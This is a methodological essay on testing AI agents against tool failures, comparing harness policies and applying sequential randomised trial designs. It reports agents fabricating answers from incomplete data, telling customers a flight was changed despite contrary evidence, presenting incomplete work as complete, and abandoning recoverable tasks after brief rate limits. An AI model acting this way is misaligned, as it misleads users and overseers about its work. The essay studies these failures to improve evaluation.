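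Compared with the neutral reminder, the advice lowered the rate of full success by 8.3 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, did not change it for GPT-4.1 mini, and raised it by 1.1 points for GPT-4.1. The GPT-4.1 result is inconclusive because some runs have unknown outcomes, so the difference across all planned pairs could be anywhere from −4.6 to +11.1 points.

The harm to GPT-4o mini came from 20 pairs of runs in which the agent succeeded with the neutral reminder but failed with the advice. All 20 involved rate limits, which blocked requests for only one or five seconds. The advised agents still had their tools but made no further calls and reported that the task was incomplete. The advice included the instruction "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." This may have led the agents to treat a temporary fault as permanent, though Gupta could not isolate which part of the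 message was responsible.

With a revised form of guidance, the agent reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 planned runs on six related tasks, compared with 142 of 192 under neutral feedback. But the guidance also gave the agent information from the harness's records that it had not seen, so the gain cannot be attributed to the advice alone. Finding the best response to a particular fault requires randomising the response after the fault has occurred, as the sequential trials described later do.

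### Confident answers from incomplete data

An agent that fails to recover can still report the failure, which lets someone else fix it. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) measured how often agents instead present a wrong answer as fact. Their test environment, RetryRealistic, has real files, databases and permissions, and each of its 30 tasks was designed to have an alternative route. They injected nine types of fault over 2,100 runs and classified each final answer as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. "Fabricated" covers any wrong or unsupported value that the agent asserted.

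| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. A success rate alone would not show this difference.

The type of fault affected how runs ended more than the choice of model did. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38% of runs ended in fabrication. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a sales file and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the operating system denied access to a file, 78% of runs ended in an honest failure.

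To test whether the content of the result caused this difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the point of failure fixed and varied only what the tool returned:

| Tool's response | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A statement that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

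This is good evidence that misleading content prompts wrong answers. The evidence on retries is weaker. When the fault was permanent, 7% of runs with at least three retries of a visibly failing call ended in fabrication, compared with 21% of runs with one retry or none. But runs with incomplete data always fall into the low-retry group, because incomplete data never produces a visible failure. When the researchers looked only at runs where access was denied, the fabrication rate was 11–15% however often the agent retried.

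Instructing the agents to act without first writing out their reasoning raised fabrication from 17% to 26% and left correct recovery unchanged. Adding an instruction never to invent values lowered fabrication to 14% overall but did not help with incomplete data, which an agent must notice before it can report.

### Whether the agent could have noticed

Re-planning is a response to feedback, so a test of it has to give the agent feedback that something is wrong. With a silent fault, the agent may never get that feedback. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in a simulated airline and shop. In one of its faults, the agent asks to change a flight and the tool reports success, but the reservation stays the same. The agent can discover this only by looking up the reservation again.

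Suppose one agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and then looks up the reservation. Another looks up the reservation first, sees the old flight, and still tells the customer that the flight has changed. A simple score would be the same for both runs, although only the second agent made the claim after seeing evidence against it.

He and colleagues therefore recorded when the contradicting information appeared in each run. In their main analysis of the flight fault, agents relied on the false report of success in 101 of 141 runs:

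| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before first relying on the false report | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

Only the first 17 runs show agents disregarding evidence they already had. In the 57 runs in the last row, the agents never saw the old flight, so those runs don't show how they would have re-planned if they had. But these agents did fail to check, which may itself be a fault when a check takes little effort and an error has serious consequences.

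The models differed greatly in whether they checked the reservation. GPT-5.6 Luna looked it up before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never looked it up in 30 runs and relied on the false report every time. Its 100% failure rate therefore reflects a failure to check, and its ability to re-plan remains unknown. The harness also affected the results. In a paired test, removing a cue to re-read the reservation reduced the number of runs in which the model checked it from 61 to 18 out of 115, and increased the number in which the model relied on the false report from 76 to all 115.

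Some faults can be detected from the record that contains them. In another experiment, He and colleagues changed the return date in a reservation so that it conflicted with the outbound flight shown in the same record. Agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs. This is much stronger evidence that agents fail to use available information, because they did not have to look for it.

The same test helps interpret the other benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues instructed the model that generated ToolMaze's wrong results to make them detectable by common sense, for example by giving a negative price. The result itself should therefore usually reveal the error, so a failure to react is informative. In RetryRealistic, however, a truncated file may look complete. An agent that correctly adds up the rows it received may have had no sign of a problem, even though its answer counts as fabricated.

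### Comparing with the same task without the fault

A low score under faults can also mean that the agent would have failed anyway. On ToolMaze with the standard prompt, temporary errors lower Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 77.0% to 49.0%, while Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's stays about the same, at 42.0% without faults and 42.3% with them. An evaluator who saw only the scores with errors might conclude that Claude copes better with them, even though its success rate fell by 28 points.

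Both comparisons are useful. Claude is the better choice for completing these tasks with unreliable tools, but it has more to gain from better recovery. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, define the loss for a fixed policy as its value with working tools minus its value with unreliable ones:

loss = V(π, no fault) − V(π, fault)

In their own benchmark, every task can still be solved despite the faults, and the best of twelve models answered 51.3% correctly. That figure alone does not show how many of the failures were caused by the faults.

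Bench2Robust reports both values for seven models on ten sets of tasks. Success fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by as much as 46.7 percentage points. The conditions were harsh, with up to five random faults in a run in addition to any tools the scenario blocked. Impossible tasks appeared only in training because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping correctly, so these results do not measure whether agents give up when they should.

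The size of a loss also depends on the starting score. On telecom tasks, Qwen3-4B lost only 1.8 points, but it had started at 21.1%. GLM-4.7 lost 21.1 points and still completed 68.4% of the tasks. Ranking the models by loss alone would favour Qwen3-4B, even though it completed far fewer tasks, so an evaluator should report both the starting and final scores.

Fault-free runs can also show whether an intervention improves recovery specifically or performance in general. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B notes on which tools could replace one another, when to retry and how often runs had recovered from similar errors. Success under faults rose from 20.1% to 36.9%, while success without faults rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, so the notes helped mainly with faults. However, the harness updated the notes after each test task using the benchmark's score, which a deployed agent may not have.

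In Gupta's control runs, which had neutral feedback and no injected fault, GPT-4.1 produced the correct files and issue in all 32 runs with known outcomes. It met the full requirements in only 17 of them, because it skipped required reading and verification in the other 15. An evaluator who saw only the faulted runs might have blamed such omissions on the faults.

Comparing success rates with and without a tool failure is misleading when the failure changes what counts as success. On ToolMaze's single chains, success means completing the task when the tools work, but stopping correctly when a tool fails permanently. The difference between the two rates doesn't measure a decline in one ability, so it is better to report these cases separately.

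### Runs that never reach the fault

Some agents fail or take another route before making the call that the evaluator has sabotaged. ToolMaze leaves these runs out when it calculates recovery rates, but the remaining runs may then involve different tasks for each agent.

Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and two agents both recover from 80% of faults on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones. The stronger agent reaches the fault in every task, so its recovery rate is 60%. The weaker agent reaches it only in the easy tasks, so its rate is 80%. The weaker agent scores higher even though both recover equally well on tasks of the same difficulty.

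ToolMaze's results may include a case of this. The figures below are for the 100 tasks with a direct substitute, under the standard prompt and with a temporary error. The number of runs that reached the fault is calculated from the published percentages.

| | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the fault | about 60 | about 93 |
| Recovery rate among those runs | 68% | 65% |
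| Success across all 100 tasks | 39% | 57% |
| Success without the fault | 42% | 81% |

Qwen has a slightly higher recovery rate, but it encountered the fault in far fewer tasks. If the tasks in which it never reached the fault were the harder ones, the two rates are not comparable.

Requiring agents to pass the fault-free version first can cause the same problem. He and colleagues injected a fault only if the model had already solved the task without one. This rules out tasks beyond the model, but each model is then tested on its own set of tasks. For one type of fault in the shop, the models qualified for between 18 and 22 of the 30 cases. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis of when contradicting information appeared, using only the cases that all the models had solved, and the differences between models remained.

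The safest main result includes every run to which the evaluator assigned a fault. Kaynar and colleagues report their results this way, although 118 of their 2,100 runs never reached the fault and another 84 received a truncation that changed nothing. Their figures therefore measure how often an agent succeeds when a fault is in place, whether or not the agent encounters it. An evaluator can reduce missed faults by placing them early, at a call that every agent has to make. The evaluator can also start paired runs from a state saved just before the fault, as later experiments with stale observations do.

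Selection after the fault can also bias a comparison. Among Gupta's GPT-4o mini runs that hit a rate limit and then received a message, 45 of 47 succeeded with the neutral reminder and 25 of 45 with advice. Gupta warns against attributing this gap to the advice, because the harness sent a message only to agents that tried to finish too early, and these could be different kinds of runs in each group. Across all three models, 23 pairs had different outcomes and a message in only one run. In all 23, the run without a message succeeded, but those runs may have needed no help. Comparing all 216 planned pairs for each model avoids this problem. In that comparison, GPT-4o mini's success rate was 8.3 percentage points lower with advice than with the neutral reminder, while the gap among the selected runs was about 40 points.

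## Comparing complete policies by randomising whole runs

Gupta's comparison of planned pairs was reliable because a run's group did not depend on anything that happened during the run. The simplest valid test of any assigned policy uses the same principle. Before each run, the evaluator picks one complete policy at random, and the harness applies it until the run ends. After all the runs, the evaluator compares the policies' average final outcomes.

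In the order-lookup test, a coin toss before each conversation could decide whether the harness uses the re-planning rule or only passes on errors. Because the toss comes before the agent's first action, the two groups differ only in the policy and by chance. The average outcome of runs assigned to a policy π therefore estimates its value:

E[Y | assigned to π] = E[Y(π)] = V(π)

The comparison uses final outcomes, which already reflect how often lookups fail, what the agent does next and whether it follows the advice, so the evaluator does not need to know these separately. In the worked example, by contrast, each policy's value was calculated from separate rates of immediate success and rescue, so an error in any of those rates would have affected the result.

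### Matching runs by task

An evaluator with a resettable environment can run the same task under every policy, whereas a patient usually cannot start again with a different treatment. Comparing outcomes task by task removes much of the noise caused by differences in task difficulty.

Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. Policy A succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and policy B succeeds on 98% and 42%, so their values are 0.60 and 0.70. If each policy gets its own random set of 400 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 percentage points. If both policies run on the same 400 tasks, the standard error falls to about 2.7 points, and the evaluator needs 37% fewer runs for the same precision.

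Language models also choose their words partly at random, so an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Repeating each task under each policy averages out this variation, but it provides no evidence about other tasks. Three runs on each of 23 tasks are still a sample of 23 tasks, and the uncertainty calculation should reflect that.

Even when every task runs under every policy, the evaluator should randomise the order of the runs. The company hosting a model may update it during the experiment, and if all of one policy's runs came first, the update's effect would look like a difference between the policies.

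### Real plans and sham plans

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, used matched whole runs to test whether giving an agent a plan improves its success. The agents handled customer requests in the retail part of τ²-bench, a simulated shop with a hidden check of the final result. Each task ran under four conditions:

| Condition | What the harness adds |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Nothing beyond the task, the tools and the standard instructions |
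| Fixed | A plan for that task, written in advance and identical for every model |
| Sham | Words from the shop's rules in random order, with the same word count and packaging as the Fixed plan |
| Self | A plan that the model writes before it starts |

The sham plan works like a placebo. A real plan supplies useful content, but it also lengthens the prompt and adds a block of text labelled as a task plan. Either change could affect the agent, so comparing Fixed with Minimal would mix those effects with the effect of the content. Fixed and Sham have the same label and word count, so neither can explain a difference between them.

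The main analysis covers 265 matched pairs of runs from four models and 23 tasks. Fixed plans raised success by 7.17 percentage points over sham plans, a net gain of 19 successes, with a 90% interval of 1.15 to 13.36 points. Zhang and colleagues calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, together with all their runs, to allow for the small number of tasks. The evidence is fairly weak, because a rough calculation from the published figures puts the lower end of the more common 95% interval at about zero.

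A sham that confused the agents would make any real plan look good, so the researchers also compared Sham with Minimal. Sham did 1.89 points better, with an interval of −3.45 to 7.09. The comparison shows no sign that the shuffled words did harm, but the interval is too wide to rule out a small effect in either direction.

The shuffled-word control cannot show whether the agents needed a plan for their specific task or would have benefited from any readable list of steps. A coherent but generic plan would be a better control for that. The Fixed plans may also have given the agents information they would not normally have at the start. One plan, for an exchange of a water bottle and a lamp, ranked the lamp's possible power sources by preference and included a step for a customer who revises the request. An agent would usually learn such details from the customer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge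 that they have no full record of what the plans' author knew when writing them.

The study was also not a strict randomised trial. It reports no random run order, and 213 of the 1,440 planned runs are missing. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, runs took an average of 61 seconds with a Fixed plan and 289 seconds with a sham, although the numbers of tool calls and tokens were similar. The researchers did not find a single cause. Slower servers would not necessarily affect success, but a random order would have spread any differences in server speed across the conditions.

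The researchers rightly kept runs in their assigned groups even when the runs ended early. In 25 of the 265 pairs, at least one run ended before the harness had inserted any text, and all of these runs failed. Leaving out those pairs would have changed the estimate only slightly, to 7.50 points.

The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Success under Minimal | Fixed minus Sham (points) | 90% interval |
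|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60% | +13.4 | 1.5 to 24.6 |
| Qwen Turbo | 10% | +13.3 | 5.0 to 21.7 |
| Doubao Pro | 52% | +4.3 | −7.2 to 15.9 |
| Kimi 32k | 12% | −1.4 | −11.6 to 8.7 |

Qwen and Kimi had similar success rates without a plan, but only Qwen appears to have benefited from one. None of these differences is statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for testing several models. If either DeepSeek or Qwen is left out, the interval for the remaining three models includes zero. The main analysis excludes a fifth model, MiniMax, because it never succeeded under Minimal. It also never succeeded under Fixed or Sham.

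The Self results suggest that the source of the plan matters too. Qwen did 16.9 points better with its own plans than with shams. The other three models did somewhat worse with their own plans than with the Fixed ones, though these differences are uncertain. A team that found a benefit from hand-written plans could not assume that asking the agent to plan would help as much.

### Randomising live sessions in Agent Arena

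Evaluators cannot ask a real user to bring the same job twice, so in live use they have to rely on random assignment. Arena, a company known for ranking AI models by users' votes, applied this approach to agents in June 2026. Its users bring their own work, such as writing code or researching a topic, and the service handled about 128,000 sessions in one week.

Arena's method, causal tracing, treats an agent as a set of components and draws each one independently at random for every session. The components could include the main model, the tools, the system prompt and the harness. The June leaderboard ranked only the main model, which selects the tools to call. The leaderboard therefore compares the models' own ways of working and does not test assigned rules for re-planning.

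Arena measures five signals:

| Signal | What counts as good |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on a task is "approve" |
| Praise versus complaint | Messages praising the work outnumber complaints |
| Steerability | The user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it |
| Bash recovery | After causing an error on the command line, the agent needs few further commands before one runs without error |
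| Tool hallucination | The agent never calls a tool that does not exist |

For each signal, Arena estimates how much better sessions go with a given model than with one drawn at random from a baseline, usually with equal chances for every model. If three models succeed in 60%, 70% and 80% of sessions, the baseline is 70% and their scores are −10, 0 and +10. Each score depends on the other models in the pool, so adding a model that succeeds in 50% of sessions would lower the baseline to 65% and raise the other three scores by five points. The calculation gives more weight to recent sessions, and a model's overall score is the average of its scores on the five signals.

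Randomisation makes the comparison between models fair, but the signals may still not measure what an evaluator cares about. Users can approve work without noticing its errors. Arena reports that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, and a model that does this convincingly could earn praise for it. The recovery signal requires only a command that runs, so an agent that responds to an error by listing the files in a folder counts as having recovered, even if it has made no progress.

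Two of the signals also exist only in some sessions, because bash recovery requires an error that the model caused and steerability requires a correction from the user. These scores therefore have the same selection problem as ToolMaze's recovery rates, and random assignment at the start does not remove it. These criticisms apply to the June version, as Arena announced revised signals and definitions in a notice dated November 2026.

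Arena also has a commercial interest in the results. Arena (2026) announced a $200 million funding round at a $3.1 billion valuation, and promotes Max, its own product for routing requests to models, by citing Max's performance in Agent Arena. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among Arena's backers and says Arena sells evaluation products to businesses. The founders say their method is structurally neutral. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the company publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data so anyone can audit the leaderboard. For Agent Arena, a full audit would also have to check how Arena turned users' messages into signals.

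### Which decision made the difference

A whole-run trial can show that one policy is better than another without showing why. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two harnesses for the same coding agent. One supplied the full conversation, while the other shortened older tool results as the conversation grew and reacted when the agent repeated itself or stalled. A difference in success could come from either feature or from both together.

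The order-lookup policy also has two parts, a new plan after "not found" and a single retry after a timeout. Suppose it raises success by 8 percentage points overall. This could be the result of a 30-point gain in the 30% of runs where an order is not found and a 10-point loss in the 10% where the lookup times out:

0.30 × 30 − 0.10 × 10 = 8

The shop would then do better to drop the timeout rule, but the overall result gives no hint of this.

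The evaluator can recover part of the answer by comparing the two groups separately for runs whose first failure is "not found" and runs whose first failure is a timeout. This comparison is fair because both policies behave identically until the first failed lookup, so the type of that failure cannot depend on which policy the run received. The same comparison at the second failure would not be fair, because the response to the first failure affects which runs fail again. Even at the first failure, the comparison measures the effect of everything the policy does from then on, including its response to any second failure.

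### Untested combinations and the number of policies

As the worked example showed, results for separate changes do not reveal how the changes will work together. In a second retail experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared several harness features with matched Minimal runs, on tasks that required changes to the shop's records:

| Added to the harness | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|
| Fixed plan | +19.0 |
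| Rules for coordinating tool calls | +7.0 |
| Evaluation and repair of the agent's responses | +4.3 |
| All of these, plus memory and a final check | −4.1 |

The combined harness did slightly worse than no additions, even though the separate gains add up to a large improvement. These estimates are noisy. Runs with only the final check did 6.6 points better than Minimal, although the check happens after the agent has finished and cannot change whether it succeeds.

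The choice of model can also change which harness is best. *How good is your harness?* found that some harnesses worked better with some models than with others on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Harnesses may also differ more in token use than in success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. For a given model, success rates differed between harnesses by at most 8 points, but tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

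Randomising each component independently, as Arena plans to do, covers many combinations at once. But averaging a component's effect over the others can hide the best combination. In the worked example, if half the runs retry and half re-plan, A averages 0.69 and B averages 0.70, so the two actions look almost equal even though B with re-planning is by far the best policy. To find it, the evaluator has to compare the four combinations separately.

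The number of combinations grows quickly. The order-lookup specification has three options at each of the first two failed lookups. A policy that ignores the type of error needs only two choices, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 such policies. If the policy can respond to the type of error, it needs a choice for each of two situations at the first failure and four at the second, which gives 3⁶ = 729 policies. Testing them all at 400 runs each would take 291,600 runs. That would cost about $4,000 at about 1.4 cents per run, the cost of minimal runs in the second retail experiment. For longer tasks at a dollar per run, it would cost almost $300,000.

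Much of that money would be spent collecting the same information repeatedly. Suppose the first lookup times out, the harness repeats the call, and no other lookup fails. That run is consistent with 243 of the 729 policies, but a simple comparison of whole runs counts it towards only the one assigned at the start. Randomising again after each failure lets a run count towards all the policies it is consistent with.

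## Sequential trials that randomise again after feedback

In a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, or SMART, researchers randomise some or all participants more than once. Medical and behavioural researchers use the design to compare policies that change a treatment depending on how each person responds. Murphy pioneered it, building on work by Lavori and Dawson, according to *Time-varying SMART design and data analysis methods for evaluating adaptive intervention effects*.

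In a typical SMART, researchers randomise everyone to one of two first treatments and later classify each person as a responder or a non-responder. Responders stay on their first treatment, while non-responders are randomised again between two follow-up treatments. Researchers fix the measure of response before the trial begins because it is part of the policies under test. Statisticians often call this measure a tailoring variable, as *Simulation-based Power Analysis for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2026) notes.

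Such a trial contains four complete policies, called its embedded policies, one for each combination of first treatment and follow-up. A participant counts towards a policy if the treatments they received agree with it. Someone who responds to the first treatment therefore counts towards two policies, because the two differ only in what they prescribe for non-responders.

### A completed trial with 15 policies

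ADAPT-R, the HIV trial that an earlier example of a policy came from, had a more complex structure. In *Adaptive Strategies for Retention in Care among Persons Living with HIV*, Geng, Odeny and colleagues (2023) explain that no single intervention had worked for everyone. In an earlier trial, text messages raised viral suppression from 48% to 57%, so about half of the patients did not need the messages and 43% needed something else.

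The researchers randomised 1,809 adults in Kenya who had recently started treatment to standard care, weekly text messages, or a payment of about $3 for each on-time clinic visit. If a patient lapsed, meaning they were 14 days late for a visit during the first year, the researchers randomised them again to standard outreach, messages plus payments, or a peer navigator (a lay health worker who helped with whatever was keeping them away). If a patient receiving messages or payments went a year without a lapse, the researchers also randomised them again, to either continue or stop receiving them.

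| Patients randomised | Measure | Result for each option |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,809 | No lapse in the first year | Standard care 70.7%, messages 71.7%, payments 79.7% |
| 312 who lapsed | Returned to the clinic within a year | Standard outreach 55.7%, messages plus payments 69.5%, navigator 69.1% |
| 389 with no lapse on messages | No lapse in the next year | Stop 72.2%, continue 67.8% |
| 517 with no lapse on payments | No lapse in the next year | Stop 60.3%, continue 83.5% |

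Of the 15 embedded policies, three start with standard care, one for each option after a lapse. Six start with messages and six with payments, because those policies also specify whether to continue after a year without a lapse. The next table compares three of the 15 with standard care throughout, giving differences in percentage points with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Start with | After a lapse | If no lapse | Share of time in care | Viral suppression at two years |
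|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Navigator | Continue | +7.2 (3.7 to 10.7) | +8.2 (2.2 to 14.2) |
| Messages | Messages plus payments | Continue | +4.4 (0.6 to 8.2) | +2.9 (−3.6 to 9.5) |
| Payments | Standard outreach | Stop | +2.2 (−1.4 to 5.9) | −2.0 (−8.2 to 4.2) |

Payments produced the best results in the first year, but the policy that stopped them after a year had no clear advantage over standard care. Geng and colleagues observe that more patients lapsed because the payments stopped than had benefited from them at the start. They suggest that stopping may have harmed some people who would have stayed in care without ever being paid. A one-year trial of payments would have ended too early to detect this.

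The short-term results after a lapse were misleading too. Navigators brought back almost the same share of patients as messages plus payments did. But compared with standard outreach, navigators raised viral suppression by 21.6 points and messages plus payments by only 6.8, although the intervals for these two estimates overlap. The policy of messages followed by a navigator also did about as well as the best policy, even though messages had no clear effect on lapses in the first year.

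The best follow-up did not seem to depend on the first treatment, unlike in the worked example of actions A and B, because the navigators' benefit was similar whichever treatment patients had started with. But the 312 patients were spread over nine combinations, with about 35 in each, so the trial could have missed a moderate difference. The intervals are also not adjusted for the number of comparisons. Midway through the trial, the researchers changed the main outcome from viral suppression to time in care because clinics had begun to monitor patients more closely. The best policy improved both outcomes, so its result does not depend on that change.

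### How a SMART differs from similar designs

*The Comprehensive Adaptive Multisite Prevention of University Student Suicide Trial*, a protocol for a student mental health study, calls the SMART a type of factorial design, which tests several choices in combination. Every participant in an ordinary factorial trial receives an option for every choice, whereas the later choices a participant faces in a SMART depend on what has happened to them so far. ADAPT-R, for example, offered navigators only to patients who lapsed and tested stopping only in those who did not.

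Researchers can draw every random assignment before a trial begins. ADAPT-R's statistician prepared sealed envelopes for every stage at the start, and nobody learned a patient's second assignment until the patient qualified for it. An evaluator of agents could likewise draw both assignments before a run, as long as the second has no effect until the first action fails. Drawing the second assignment after the failure, however, makes it easier to balance the groups and to offer different options after different errors.

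Two one-stage trials, one comparing first actions and one comparing follow-ups, can miss the best combination, as in the worked example. The follow-up trial would normally use failures from the team's existing harness. If that harness starts with A, the team would never see how well re-planning works after B. The team could fix this by collecting failures after both actions on the same kinds of task, but that would amount to running a SMART in two parts.

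People also confuse SMARTs with response-adaptive trials, in which researchers use earlier participants' results to change the odds of assignment for later ones. In a standard SMART, the odds stay fixed, and only a participant's own response affects which options they face. *Recent innovations in adaptive trial designs* describes SMARTs as "not technically adaptive", since the trial's design does not change. Researchers can combine the two methods, as *Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials (smarts)* shows in simulations.

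### A proposed trial for an agent

Nobody appears to have published a SMART on a language-model agent, so the trial described here is a proposed design with invented results. The closest work is by Sawarni and colleagues, who randomised interventions at every eligible decision point within a run. They note that earlier randomised studies of AI systems mainly assigned treatments to whole tasks or runs.

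The proposed trial has 800 runs and uses the options from the worked example. The harness starts 400 runs with A and 400 with B. If the first action fails, the harness randomises the run again, with equal chances of a retry or a re-plan. If the success rates are those given earlier, the expected results are:

| First action | Immediate successes | Rescued by a retry | Rescued by a re-plan |
|---|---|---|---|
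| A | 240 of 400 | 16 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| B | 200 of 400 | 10 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The policy "start with B, and re-plan if it fails" is consistent with the 200 runs that succeeded immediately and the 100 failures that the harness sent to re-plan. Of these 300 runs, 270 succeeded, a success rate of 0.90, but the policy's true value is 0.85.

The simple rate is too high because it includes too few initial failures. If every run followed this policy, half would fail at first. Only a third of these 300 runs failed at first, because the harness sent B's other 100 failures to retry.

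Weights correct the imbalance. An immediate success had a 1 in 2 chance of agreeing with the policy, since only its first assignment mattered. A failed run had a 1 in 4 chance, since both assignments had to match. Each run's weight is 1 divided by its chance, so immediate successes count as 2 and re-randomised runs as 4:

(2 × 200 + 4 × 70) / (2 × 200 + 4 × 100) = 680 / 800 = 0.85

The same calculation recovers the values of the other three policies:

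| Policy | Runs that agree | Unweighted success rate | Weighted successes | Policy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then retry | 320 | 256 / 320 = 0.80 | 2 × 240 + 4 × 16 = 544 | 544 / 800 = 0.68 |
| A, then re-plan | 320 | 260 / 320 = 0.81 | 2 × 240 + 4 × 20 = 560 | 560 / 800 = 0.70 |
| B, then retry | 300 | 210 / 300 = 0.70 | 2 × 200 + 4 × 10 = 440 | 440 / 800 = 0.55 |
| B, then re-plan | 300 | 270 / 300 = 0.90 | 2 × 200 + 4 × 70 = 680 | 680 / 800 = 0.85 |

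Without weights, the estimated success rates of all four policies are 5 to 15 points too high, and the gap between the two re-planning policies shrinks from 15 points to about 9. Omitting the weights can also reverse the ranking of two policies that are close. If re-planning rescued 42% of B's failures instead of 70%, B with re-planning would still be slightly better than A with re-planning (0.71 versus 0.70), but the unweighted rates would rank it slightly worse (0.807 versus 0.813).

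Ghosh and colleagues derive the same weights of 2 and 4 for their weight-loss trial, which also re-randomises only non-responders. Their general formula works for unequal odds too. If π₁ is the chance of the first assignment and π₂ the chance of the second, then

weight = 1 / π₁ for a run with one assignment

weight = 1 / (π₁ × π₂) for a run with two

If the harness sent three-quarters of failures to re-plan, those runs would have a weight of 1 / (0.5 × 0.75), or about 2.7. To compare all the policies in one analysis, researchers often enter each responder twice, once for each policy consistent with the responder's treatment. *Inverse probability weighted estimation of dynamic treatment regimen means* describes this step. Researchers must count both copies as one participant when they calculate uncertainty, because the duplicate adds no evidence.

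### Getting more from the same runs

The weights above use the planned odds, but in a real trial the groups will rarely split exactly in half. If the harness sends 110 of B's 200 failures to re-plan, it is better to use the observed share, 110/200, than the planned half. The weighted success rate then equals *p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*, the formula from the worked example, with *p* and *r* set to the rates observed in the trial.

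Montoya, Kosorok and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Approaches for Analysis of SMARTs*, tested this small change in simulations based on ADAPT-R. Using observed shares instead of the planned odds cut the variance of the estimates by about two-thirds.

They also analysed the real trial with a method that adjusts for patients' characteristics, such as age and earlier viral load. Intervals from the weighting methods were about twice as wide, and with weighting alone none of the five planned comparisons would have been statistically significant. An evaluator of agents could adjust for the type of task and its difficulty, as measured in earlier runs. Running each task once with A and once with B would help further, for the reasons given in the previous section.

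A SMART can be more precise than a whole-run trial of the same size, because immediate successes count towards two policies. The standard error for "A, then retry" would be about 3.3 percentage points in a whole-run trial with 800 runs split equally between the four policies, but is about 2.7 in the SMART. The standard error for "B, then re-plan" only falls from 2.5 to 2.4, because most of the uncertainty there comes from the 100 runs that re-planned, and a whole-run trial would have about as many. The SMART also directly measures what each follow-up achieved after each first action.

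An evaluator loses these advantages by comparing only the first actions and averaging over the follow-ups, because A and B then look almost equal, as the previous section showed. In *Adaptive dietary and exercise strategies for weight loss in Adults with Prediabetes*, Ellison, El Zein and colleagues (2025) chose the sample size of their SMART to compare two starting diets in this way.

### What counts as a response

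In the worked example, it is obvious whether the first action succeeded. In a real run, the harness must decide this before the run ends, so it cannot use the final score. The simplest rule is to treat any result without an error message as a response. Runs that pass this test may still fail later, and the evaluator scores them by their final outcome like any others.

Some failures will come without an error message. Suppose that 40 of A's 160 failures include a false report of success. The harness leaves these runs alone, and they all fail. That leaves 120 failures to randomise, and re-planning rescues 15 of the 60 sent to it. The value of "A, then re-plan" is now

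(2 × 240 + 4 × 15) / 800 = 0.675

instead of 0.70. This estimate is correct for the policy under test, because a harness that reacts only to error messages cannot rescue failures that produce none. If the team wants to catch silent failures, it has to change the measure of response, for example by having the harness check the database after each action. That creates a new policy, with its own costs and false alarms.

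Another choice is how poor a response should trigger the second stage. Ellison and colleagues classified people as non-responders if they had lost less than 2.5% of their weight after four weeks. They chose this cutoff because a loss of that size exceeds normal daily variation and so is probably real. They expected 67% of participants to fall short, but only about 55% did, so they randomised just 46 people between exercise counselling and restricted eating hours. They found no difference between the two, but with so few people they could have missed a difference large enough to matter.

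For an agent, the harness could intervene after one failed call or wait for two in a row. Intervening after one failure gives the trial more runs to randomise, but some of those agents would have recovered without help. Waiting avoids unnecessary interventions, but the help may come too late to fix the damage. An evaluator can try several thresholds in a simulation beforehand, as *Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART) to identify optimal sequences* did for a diabetes trial. The research centre d3c lists which threshold to use among the questions a SMART can answer. In an agent trial, the harness could randomise runs to different thresholds.

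Successful runs may also be worth randomising a second time. ADAPT-R re-randomised patients who were doing well, to find out whether their payments could be stopped. Similarly, if an agent's first action succeeds, the harness could randomise whether an expensive model or a cheaper one finishes the task. Every run would then have two random assignments and a weight of 4.

### How to deliver the instruction

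The harness could implement "re-plan" by adding a sentence to the error message, sending a separate message, or making an extra model call that produces only a plan. The exact wording matters, as Gupta's experiment with recovery advice suggested, so the evaluator should fix it before the trial and report it in full.

If the harness silently repeats the failed call for the retry group but sends the other group a message asking for a new plan, the message itself could affect the result. That comparison is fine for a company choosing between automatic retries and re-planning prompts. To isolate the effect of the new plan, the harness should send both groups messages of similar length, as with the sham plans described earlier, and allow both the same number of further calls.

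The agent should also receive the instruction only after the failure. If the opening prompt revealed that a re-plan would follow, the agent might carry out its first action differently. The immediate successes under "B, then retry" and "B, then re-plan" would then come from agents given different prompts, so the evaluator could no longer count each success towards both policies.

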